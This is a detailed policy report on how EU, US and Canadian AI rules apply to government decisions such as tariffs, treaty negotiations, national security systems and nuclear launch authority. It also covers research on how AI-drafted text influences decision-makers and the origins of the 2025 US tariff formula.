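The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds companies as well as public bodies. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, the entry on admissions, as summarised in the online *Annex III index*, covers systems that determine access to education or assign people to schools and training institutions. The entry on justice covers systems that help judges research and apply the law, and the one on democratic processes covers systems meant to influence how people vote.

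The developer classifies a system according to its intended purpose. A ministry takes on the developer's duties if it uses a general chatbot for one of the listed purposes, such as assessing asylum claims. The Act exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. A public body that uses the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights and assign trained people to oversee it. In exceptional cases, such as a threat to public security, a national authority can temporarily allow the use of a system before the developer has completed the required checks.

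These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but do not apply yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, and the duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. The delay gives European ministries 16 more months to use AI for a listed purpose without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although data protection and other laws still apply.

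The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. But if police also use a military image-recognition system for ordinary investigations, the Act covers that use.

### Testing the rules on a tariff and a treaty

Suppose a trade ministry asks a model to propose a tariff rate for every imported product, and the minister adopts most of them. Under US federal rules, this use would not be presumed high-impact, because the list of presumed high-impact uses includes enforcing trade restrictions but not deciding to impose them. An official could still argue that it meets the general definition because a tariff has a material effect on a strategic resource such as gallium. That argument is plausible, but the agency that wants to use the model would have to make it against its own interest.

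The earlier American rules were even less likely to cover the tariffs of April 2025, which Trump announced while M-24-10 was still in force. No official has established whether a chatbot supplied the formula. Even if one did, the rights category would not have applied, because the formula set rates for 57 economies and did not concern "a specific individual or entity". The safety category would have applied only if the formula significantly affected something like critical infrastructure.

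M-25-21 covers the Executive Office of the President, including the US Trade Representative, whose staff work on tariffs. But its instructions are addressed to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. M-25-21 rests on a different statute, but a president who asked a chatbot for tariff rates would still have a good argument that the memorandum did not apply.

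Canada's directive does not cover the tariff schedule because it is not a decision about a client. The Government of Canada does suggest that departments consider following the directive voluntarily for systems that support policy decisions, though the offices in the greatest hurry are the least likely to do so. Neither the American memorandum nor the European list contains a similar suggestion.

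A Canadian department that did volunteer would find the questionnaire poorly suited to tariffs. A third of the risk points come from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information. A tariff model that ran entirely on published trade statistics could score nothing on those questions. Even with the maximum score on everything else, it would then have 114 points, or 67%, which would put it at Level III at most. It would therefore not need the Treasury Board's approval, even if it helped set every tariff in the country and could make very large mistakes.

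The EU's list has no entry for trade policy either. The European Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas, so adding tariff decisions would take new legislation.

A foreign ministry might ask a model what to demand and what to concede in talks on a fisheries treaty. The outcome could decide whether fishing towns survive, but choosing a negotiating position affects nobody's legal rights until the governments sign something. None of the three sets of rules lists this use as high-stakes. The American rules also exclude national security systems, which US law defines broadly enough to include systems that handle information classified for foreign policy reasons. If the ministry keeps its fallback positions on such a system, M-25-21 does not apply. Some commenters on the 2024 rules feared that agencies would use a trivial security purpose to escape them. OMB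 replied that a presidential order required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify.

The results are odd when related tasks are put side by side.

| Use of AI | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the tariff schedule | Not listed; definition arguable | Voluntary only | Not listed |
| Ruling that one importer evaded a tariff | Presumed high-impact | Covered | Not listed |
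| Choosing a negotiating position | Not listed; excluded on national security systems | Voluntary only | Not listed; excluded if purely for national security |
| Translating the other side's remarks | Presumed high-impact if they directly inform a decision; excluded on national security systems | Voluntary only | Not listed |

American rules require a customs officer who relies on AI to penalise one shipment to follow all seven practices, but they may not require any of them when an economist relies on AI to choose the tariff rate for every shipment. Similarly, an interpreter's software at treaty talks could need testing and monitoring even when the model used to choose the country's demands does not. The EU AI Act does not list the customs ruling as high-risk, because its drafters deliberately kept administrative work by tax and customs authorities out of the law enforcement category.

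The rules cover some decisions with wide effects. US and EU rules both treat AI that controls an electricity network as high-stakes, and a failure there could affect millions of people. But that harm is physical, and engineers can usually trace it to the system that failed. The rules deal less well with harm that comes through prices, jobs or another government's reaction. Canada's questionnaire covers economic interests and how reversible a decision is, both of which matter for a tariff, but not escalation.

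### Why the rules stop where they do

The drafters had good reasons for focusing on individuals. Several of their safeguards, such as notice and appeals, require an identifiable person. For its 2024 lists, OMB looked for uses that were "sufficiently discrete and concrete" for safeguards to work on. It avoided broad categories, and "policy advice" would have been a very broad one.

Courts draw a similar distinction for decisions that people make without AI. In 1915 the US Supreme Court heard a complaint from a Denver property owner who had been given no hearing before an order raised the taxable value of all property in the city by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule affects so many people, they cannot all be heard individually, and that their protection is their power over the people who make the rule. In 1908 the court had required a hearing for Denver owners whom the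 city was charging for paving their street, because the amount depended on the facts of each property. The AI rules follow this distinction closely, though perhaps not deliberately.

Another argument is that voters elect leaders to choose between cheap imports and protected jobs, and no test can show which choice is correct. A chief AI officer who could stop a president from using an analysis would gain influence over policy without being elected. Parliaments, courts, rival ministries and the press already scrutinise tariffs and treaties much more closely than refused permits. Publishing an impact assessment of the model behind a negotiating position could also tell the other side what to expect.

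The objection is that these checks apply to the decision, while an AI error may be in the work that led to it. A legislator can ask why the government rejected a subsidy, but she can't ask about an option that a model left out and no official saw. Holmes's argument also depends on voters being able to find out who made the rule and how, which they can't do if nobody records what the AI contributed.

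Existing checks are also weaker for foreign policy than the argument suggests. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, but the law exempts foreign affairs functions. The administration published its 2025 tariff formula, which let critics find an apparent error, but only after the tariffs had been announced. The Supreme Court took ten months to strike the tariffs down, and elections come even later. The Court considered whether the president had the power to impose the tariffs, not whether his staff had used the right number.

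The objection does not justify applying every existing safeguard to policy work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* reports that agencies and their suppliers already find the layers of AI guidance hard to navigate, especially when deciding at what stage of a purchase to assess the risks. A rule covering all policy advice would add to that burden by requiring assessments of thousands of routine memos, and officials would soon treat the assessments as a formality.

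A government's AI rules could cover the most consequential policy decisions without covering all policy advice. A tariff order, like a refused permit, is a discrete act with a date, a signature and a legal effect. Treaty talks often have a formal starting point too. American diplomats need written authority under the State Department's Circular 175 procedure before they negotiate or conclude an international agreement. A rule could require whoever seeks that authority, or submits a tariff order for signature, to state what AI contributed and who checked it.

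A tariff model would need different safeguards from models for permits and benefits. Of the seven American practices, only the appeal requires an affected individual. Training, monitoring and human oversight could apply to it with little change, and an independent reviewer with a security clearance could read the impact assessment in secret. Testing before launch is the hardest to adapt. A department can compare a permit model's recommendations with thousands of past cases, but it can test only parts of a tariff model, such as its arithmetic and its sources. To check the choice of rates, the department would have to rely more on people who can examine the reasoning and reject it before the minister signs.

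## Prohibited and restricted uses in national security

M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, which hold US war plans, much of the country's intelligence and many of its negotiating positions. From October 2024 to June 2026, those systems had separate AI rules that included nine prohibitions. President Trump then withdrew the rules and ordered new ones that put more weight on speed and the chain of command. The limit with the widest support is that a human, not an AI system, must decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

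### The framework of October 2024

The Biden administration issued the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* in October 2024 under a presidential order, National Security Memorandum 25. It covered AI used as part of a national security system, whether at the Pentagon, in the intelligence agencies or at civilian departments such as State, Treasury and Commerce. It forbade agencies to use AI to:

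- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or a similar trait
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
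- estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike without rigorous testing and trained people responsible for the estimate
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- remove the human from "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

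Several of the prohibitions were weaker than they appeared. Those on unlawful censorship and discrimination covered conduct that was already illegal. Agencies could still use AI for casualty estimates if they tested the model, and for intelligence reports if they labelled the report. The restrictions on immigration and nuclear weapons were stricter because they limited AI's role however accurate it was. For example, a person had to make the final asylum decision even if a model would have made fewer mistakes.

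Below the prohibitions came high-impact uses. AI was high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, human or civil rights, civil liberties, privacy or safety. Agencies had to presume that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced any of these activities:

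- identifying or tracking people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a terrorist or other security threat
- determining someone's immigration status
- the activities on the civilian list of the time, if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration
- work on sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become weapons
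- running malicious software that could spread by itself, damage infrastructure or rewrite its own code unsupervised
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone

Immigration and intelligence appeared on both the high-impact and prohibited lists, at different levels of AI involvement. AI could influence an asylum case if the agency applied the safeguards, but it could not decide the case. An intelligence report based solely on AI output was high-impact if it carried a warning and prohibited if it did not. The framework therefore considered both the stakes and AI's role, as a good threshold should. However, the word "solely" made the intelligence rule easy to avoid. An analyst who added one paragraph to a model's report could argue that AI was no longer its only basis, even if the paragraph told the reader nothing new.

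An agency that wanted to use high-impact AI had to complete a risk assessment showing, among other things, that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have it evaluated by someone who had not helped develop it. It also had to train the operators, guard against automation bias, make particular people accountable for decisions based on the AI, give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses, and keep monitoring the system after launch. If the tests did not confirm that the system worked, or its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.

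As under the civilian rules, an agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices. A waiver lasted at most a year, though the officer could renew it, and the president's national security adviser had to be notified of it within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year, but the public would not have learned what the waivers were for.

### Why the framework came closer to foreign policy

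Civilian rules depend mainly on how a decision affects particular people or organisations. The framework's definition also included risks to national security and international norms, which a decision can create without affecting anyone's legal rights.

Suppose officials had asked a model on a classified system how to respond to a missile test, and its answer had become a principal basis for the response. That use would probably have counted as high-impact, so the agency would have had to test the model in a realistic setting, which is nearly impossible for such advice. A strict reading of the testing rule would therefore have barred the use, even though the list of prohibitions did not mention it. An agency in a hurry would more likely have tested the model on a few invented crises or asked for a waiver.

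The framework also required agencies to have a process for senior leaders to approve uses that could harm the country's "reputation or foreign policy interests". This might have covered the negotiating position for the fisheries treaty, which none of the civilian rules lists. But the requirement was one of the practices for high-impact AI, so an agency could have argued that it applied only to high-impact uses. Agency leaders also decided for themselves which uses could do such harm.

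Even this framework did not list diplomacy, sanctions or trade, and it applied only to national security systems. A tariff schedule that economists worked out from public statistics on an ordinary computer fell under the civilian rules, which barely covered it.

Agencies had until April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, to adopt the practices, a period of 180 days. The practices were compulsory for little more than a year before he cancelled them.

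### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", which included the framework. Under its main instructions, agencies must adopt AI faster, remove unnecessary barriers to its use, and make sure that their AI is reliable, controllable and tested. They must not use it to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. The memorandum also sets terms for AI suppliers, which came four months after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

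The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for meeting their obligations on speech, bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. A commander who relies on a model's wrong estimate of a rival's intentions breaks none of these obligations, although the ordinary rules of command still apply.

Some of the nine prohibitions survive in another form. Agencies must still obey the Constitution, and the instruction to test AI partly replaces the condition on casualty estimates. But NSPM-11 has no specific rule on nuclear weapons, inferring emotions, sorting people by biometric data, labelling AI-written intelligence, or who makes the final asylum decision.

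More detailed rules were to follow within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The memorandum ordered:

- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, from the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems
- an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, with a review every year
- a classified annex on sensitive national security issues

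The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read. The annex is not public, so if it contains strict prohibitions, neither voters nor most of the officials who advise on policy would know about them.

The governance policy has the most bearing on advice about foreign policy. NSPM-11 does not require the policy to keep any of the nine prohibitions, and directs its drafters to make it as consistent with the civilian rules in M-25-21 as is appropriate. Consistency would help departments that work under both sets of rules, but it would also carry over the civilian rules' weak coverage of foreign policy. To cover a response to a missile test, drafters would have to interpret the civilian phrase "strategic assets or resources" very broadly or add the framework's reference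 to international norms.

### The dispute over NSPM-11

The administration mainly argues that agencies need to adopt AI faster. The White House says earlier governments "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors built military AI with little regard for human oversight. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes an effort to speed up the use of advanced AI while protecting it from foreign theft. If an intelligence agency spends six months assessing a model, a better one may have replaced it by the time the agency finishes, and in the meantime its analysts miss things that the first model would have found.

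The other argument is that responsibility should rest with a single commander. The White House attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Under the 2024 framework, a chief AI officer, a governance board and privacy officials shared oversight of a system, so if its advice led to a disaster, each could blame another. A single commander who must answer for the result has a stronger reason to be careful and can adjust the safeguards to the situation, which a list written in Washington cannot do.

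Critics reply that the country lost real protections. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

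Accountability also comes too late for some decisions, since dismissing a commander after a mistaken strike doesn't undo the strike. The threat of punishment deters carelessness only if commanders know where the risk lies, and the rule on intelligence reports existed to make sure they did. A commander who doesn't know that a model wrote a report has no reason to check it for the mistakes that models make.

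Speed is a convincing reason for dropping some of the rules and a weak one for dropping others. A full risk assessment takes weeks, and an agency that had to write one for every minor tool would fall behind. But labelling a report as AI-written takes a few seconds, and requiring an official to make the final asylum decision, though slower, has little to do with keeping up with a foreign military. The administration could have cut the paperwork and kept the labelling and asylum rules.

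### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains the best-known American standard for human control of AI. It requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The people who authorise or operate these weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive does not ban such weapons. When the 2023 version was released, Breaking Defense quoted a description of it as a set of requirements that "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

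Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further help once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon can do the same, but a person watches and can intervene.

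A weapon's category therefore depends on how the military uses it as well as on what it can do. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone, the Altius, that can find and track targets by itself. The company says the drone needs only a supervising operator. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still made the final decision to attack. The same drone would belong in a different category if its users let it attack without that decision.

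"Appropriate" has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting. This is reasonable, because the time available for judgment varies widely. A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and waiting for a person to approve each shot could let the missile hit. Officers planning a raid on a building have days, so a fixed minimum would be either too strict for the ship or too lax for the raid.

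But an official can always say that the level was appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon keep it but tighten the definitions. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones to destroy a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The operator selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to it. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones hit the wrong vehicles.

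The phrase is a poor threshold because two officials could read it and reach opposite answers. A definition could set a minimum for each kind of situation without setting one level for every weapon. It could specify how old the information about a target may be, how far a drone may search, and what must happen when the facts have changed since a person approved the attack.

The directive's second gap concerns AI in a role closer to policy advice. The directive governs weapons, but AI may influence a war more through the plans that commanders read. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems fit in the Pentagon's categories. A planning agent doesn't fire anything, so it isn't obviously a weapon, even if a commander approves its plan in full. The 2024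 framework could have covered it as a high-impact use. Since June 2026, that protection has depended on whatever replaced the framework.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could settle some of this through the defence authorisation act it passes each year, which sets military policy and spending limits. On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for fiscal 2027 that included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text, most of which came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense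 bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The committee was not trying to slow the Pentagon down. Its draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. It would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It would also require that systems:

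- let a human operator supervise them
- have a way for someone to intervene or shut them down
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- give operators enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

An inspector can check most of these features, such as whether a shutdown control works or whether a log contains the data behind a target. The draft does not define how much judgment is appropriate, but without these features a person could not exercise much judgment. The recording rule would also suit policy work well. If a trade ministry had to keep the data and prompts behind a proposed tariff, a later investigator could find out what the model had contributed.

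The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records help estimate the chance of a serious error, the hardest term in the expected-harm formula, because near misses are more common than disasters. A Pentagon testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. However, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make it hard to test more systems more thoroughly.

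The fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act was still before Congress in the second week of December 2026. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee had approved its draft in early June. By mid-October, the full House had passed a version, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging lawmakers to put robust limits on military AI in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

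A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed on 8 December. It authorises $1.15 trillion, according to Carter's *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (2026). The parts on procurement and research include a pilot programme on data security for AI systems and requirements for autonomous vessels, but not the Senate committee's AI rules. Those rules may or may not appear elsewhere in the text, and they are not binding until Congress passes the bill.

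### Nuclear launch

The Senate draft contains one flat ban, on using autonomous systems and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed a similar ban in 2023.

Existing law is weaker. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it attached no penalty. The prohibition in the 2024 framework repeated a promise from the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, and a president could withdraw that promise as easily as Trump withdrew the framework. A statutory prohibition would be harder to undo because Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

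In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had said so jointly. The two countries signed no treaty, and neither can inspect the other's command systems to check whether humans keep that control.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026 and left a less detailed record. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released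 after the talks contained that agreement. Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima commitment because it includes every military decision, but it is also looser because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

Governments find it easier to ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons than to set other limits on its use. A launch is a single event that everyone can recognise, whereas nobody can say exactly when advice on a tariff becomes the decision. In the United States only the president can order a launch, so the rule does not have to distinguish among thousands of officials and tasks. Leaders also do not want to hand over this power, and the ban does not stop ministries from meeting their targets for faster paperwork. A ban on AI in targeting or sanctions, by contrast, would take away tools that officials already use and value.

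The line has these advantages because it is narrow. The table below applies the strictest and the newest wording to five ways of using AI. The Senate column assumes that "decision to initiate the launch" means only the decision itself.

| What the AI does | 2024 framework (rescinded) | Senate committee draft |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to launch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Carries out the president's order with no other person involved | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
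| Combines sensor data and reports an attack | Allowed if a human stays "in the loop" | Allowed |
| Selects the targets in the president's options | Allowed if a human stays "in the loop" | Allowed |
| Recommends a response | Allowed if a human stays "in the loop" | Allowed |

Warning systems may be the most dangerous of these uses. Suppose an AI system had combined the sensor data in the false alarm of November 1979, put the chance of an attack at 97%, and sent the figure to a president with ten minutes to act. The president would still make the decision, so the Senate ban would not apply. The framework's wording was better because it also covered actions critical to "informing" the decision. But an officer who only forwards the figure is arguably in the loop, and the framework did not specify how much that officer had to check.

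Targeting raises the same problem in peacetime, when there is more time to correct a mistake. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill on 2 June 2026 to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, and the Senate committee left that ban out. One argument for leaving it out is that a broad ban would block not only a model that writes a target list but also one that checks the list for hospitals, which could save many lives. A narrower rule could let AI flag a target for review but not add one.

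A ban on all AI that informs the president would be harder to defend, since it would forbid even using AI to translate the enemy's last message. A more workable rule would require that the president also receive at least one assessment from people who have not seen the model's output and who relied on separate evidence. That assessment could be difficult to arrange in ten minutes, which is a reason to set up the process for producing it in advance.

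Advice, unlike a launch, involves no clear event at which the rule should apply. If a model prepares three responses and a president picks one, the president has made the decision under all of these texts. To limit that kind of influence, a government would need to specify how much a model may contribute to a decision before the person who signs it is only approving the model's choice.

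## Where drafting support becomes decision-making

The official who signs a tariff order has legally made the decision, regardless of who or what drafted the order. But the signature doesn't show how much of the decision the official actually made. An office could use the term "drafting support" both when a model corrects the order's grammar, which contributes almost nothing to the decision, and when it chooses the method for setting the rates, which may contribute nearly everything.

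### Eight roles, from correcting to acting

The scale below separates the roles that AI can play in the gallium case.

| Level | AI's role | In the gallium case | What the official may never see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correcting prose | Fixes the grammar of a memo | A small change of meaning |
| 2 | Summarising | Condenses forty cables to a page | Facts left out |
| 3 | Choosing evidence | Picks the cables and customs data to use | Sources left out |
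| 4 | Choosing a method | Proposes a way to calculate a retaliatory tariff | Other methods and their results |
| 5 | Writing options | Lists a stockpile, a subsidy, a complaint and a tariff | Options left out |
| 6 | Recommending | Advises the tariff | The best case for the alternatives |
| 7 | Deciding | Sets the rate, which staff then apply | The reasons for the rate |
| 8 | Acting | Changes the rate in the customs system | The change itself, until importers complain |

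Each level gives the AI a judgment that officials would otherwise make. Levels 1 and 2 are what most people mean by drafting support. A request to "draft a two-page brief on the gallium licences" goes much further, because the model has to choose which cables matter and which responses to mention, and briefs usually end with advice. An office should therefore rate a use by the highest level the output reaches, whatever the user asked for.

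The scale doesn't rank influence. A summary may be the only thing a minister reads about a missile test, while a recommendation may be one of five that she compares. A recommendation is also easy to recognise, so she knows there is something to reject. Level 4, choosing a method, is probably the easiest to underrate because it looks like technical work for junior staff, even though a formula that covers 57 economies sets the tariff rate for each of them.

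### Influence before any recommendation

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Imagine that 37 of the 40 cables describe delays in getting gallium licences, and three report that firms applying in the local language get them within a week. A summary of the main themes would probably drop those three, and a fact-checker would find no errors in it. The minister who read it would then consider retaliation, even though a translated application form might have solved the problem.

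Models tend to drop qualifications of this kind. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to draw broader conclusions than the original text supported. Those models are now old, but the newer ones in the study generally did worse than their predecessors, so later models won't necessarily do better.

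The options matter as much as the facts. Henry Kissinger joked in his memoirs that officials who want to keep the current policy offer the president a choice of nuclear war, present policy or surrender. Officials did this long before AI, but a minister who suspects it can ask the author what else the staff considered. A model asked the same question will produce a plausible list that may have little to do with how it generated the first draft.

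Wording can change a choice even when the options stay the same. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they said one programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

People's estimates also shift towards the first number they see. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll dice, loaded to total either three or nine, before sentencing a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled three gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled nine gave almost eight, even though they knew the number came from dice. A tariff rate in a well-written draft looks much more like evidence, and a minister who cuts it from 34% to 25% may feel she has exercised independent judgment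 even if the draft's figure influenced her choice.

### Experiments on AI-written suggestions

Several experiments have tested whether AI suggestions change what their users think. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that the researchers had set to suggest next words favouring one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, their opinions had also moved towards that side, though by less.

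Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, using more serious topics such as the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice the bias. Warning people about it, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. The suggestions also influenced people more than reading similar arguments did, so writing with the suggestions seems to matter.

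*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, offers an explanation. Writers normally search their memories for something to say, but when suggestions appeared at the cursor, participants switched to judging and elaborating on those. A desk officer who works this way may reject several bad sentences and still never recall the objection she would have raised had she started from a blank page.

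The closest experiment to government work is *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), by Fisher and colleagues. Its 299 American participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They made a first allocation, discussed it with a chatbot, and made a final one. The researchers had given some of the chatbots a liberal or conservative bias. Participants with a biased chatbot moved their budgets in the direction of its bias, even when they belonged to the other party.

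None of these experiments tested serving officials. An economist who has worked on metals for ten years should be harder to persuade than a volunteer with no stake in the outcome, and the researchers deliberately biased their models. But government use could increase the effect, because officials write with the same model every day and colleagues in other agencies may be using it too. The experiments are good evidence that a draft can shift its user's view, but they don't establish how much a trade ministry's decisions would change.

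### The tariff formula of April 2025

President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs show how much a choice of method can settle. USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, the explanation from the Office of the US Trade Representative, set out to find the tariff that would eliminate the US trade deficit with each country. The formula was:

Δτ = (x − m) ÷ (ε × φ × m)

Here Δτ is the new tariff, x is US exports to the country and m is US imports from it. The term ε measures how strongly imports respond to their price, and φ measures how strongly import prices respond to the tariff. USTR set ε at 4, with a minus sign because higher prices reduce imports, and φ at 0.25.

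With these values, each percentage point of tariff raises import prices by 0.25%, and each 1% rise in price cuts imports by 4%. Each point of tariff therefore cuts imports by 0.25 × 4, or 1%, so the government needs a 67% tariff to cut imports by 67%. Because the two values multiply to one, they cancel out, and the formula reduces to the deficit divided by imports.

The United States bought about $438.9 billion of goods from China in 2024 and sold it $143.5 billion, a deficit of $295.4 billion. Dividing the deficit by imports gives 67.3%. The administration halved this and announced a tariff of 34%.

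AEI's correction replaces 0.25 with 0.945, so the two values multiply to 3.78. The result for China then falls from 67.3% to 17.8%. Half of that is 8.9%, so China's rate would have been the 10% minimum. The same change cuts every country's calculated rate to about a quarter of the original, before the minimum applies.

In its own text, USTR defines φ as the effect of tariffs on import prices but mistakenly justifies the value of 0.25 with a study's finding about retail prices. Later evidence supports the criticism. US import prices rose by 9.4% for each 10% of tariff in the first eight months of 2025, according to New York Federal Reserve research summarised by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. That is almost exactly the economists' value. Amiti, Heise and Weinstein's estimate for consumer prices, 26%, is close to 0.25, so the administration's number was reasonable for retail prices but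 not for import prices.

Correcting the number would not have fixed the method, which measures trade balances and ignores trade barriers. A week before the tariffs, India announced that it would end a 6% tax on foreign companies' advertising revenue. It still received a rate of 26%, because the formula could not account for the change.

### Did a chatbot supply it?

Within a day, people suspected that the White House had used AI to produce its tariff formula. Roberts (2025), in *Trump's tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, quoted a report in The Verge that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all gave versions of the formula when users asked for an easy way to solve trade deficits. Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* describes a similar test with ChatGPT, but concedes that outsiders could not know whether the White House had used AI.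 Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports that ChatGPT also warned that its method ignored retaliation and supply chains.

The resemblance is weak evidence. In its prompt, Computing asked for tariff rates that would "even the playing field" on the trade deficit, so it had already chosen the aim. Dividing the deficit by imports is the simplest calculation that fits that aim, and a trade adviser could have reached it as easily. The journalist James Surowiecki worked the formula out from the published rates.

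Later reporting suggests that the formula came from people. The Washington Post's *Inside President Trump’s whirlwind decision to blow up global trade* (2025) says several agencies spent weeks working on more sophisticated options. Trump himself chose the simple formula less than three hours before the announcement. The Post could not establish who had proposed it, but noted that it resembled a method that Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, published during Trump's first term. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Weighed Even Bigger Tariffs in Push by China Hawk Navarro* (2025) cites people familiar with the discussions who said that Navarro had urged a formula based on trade deficits.

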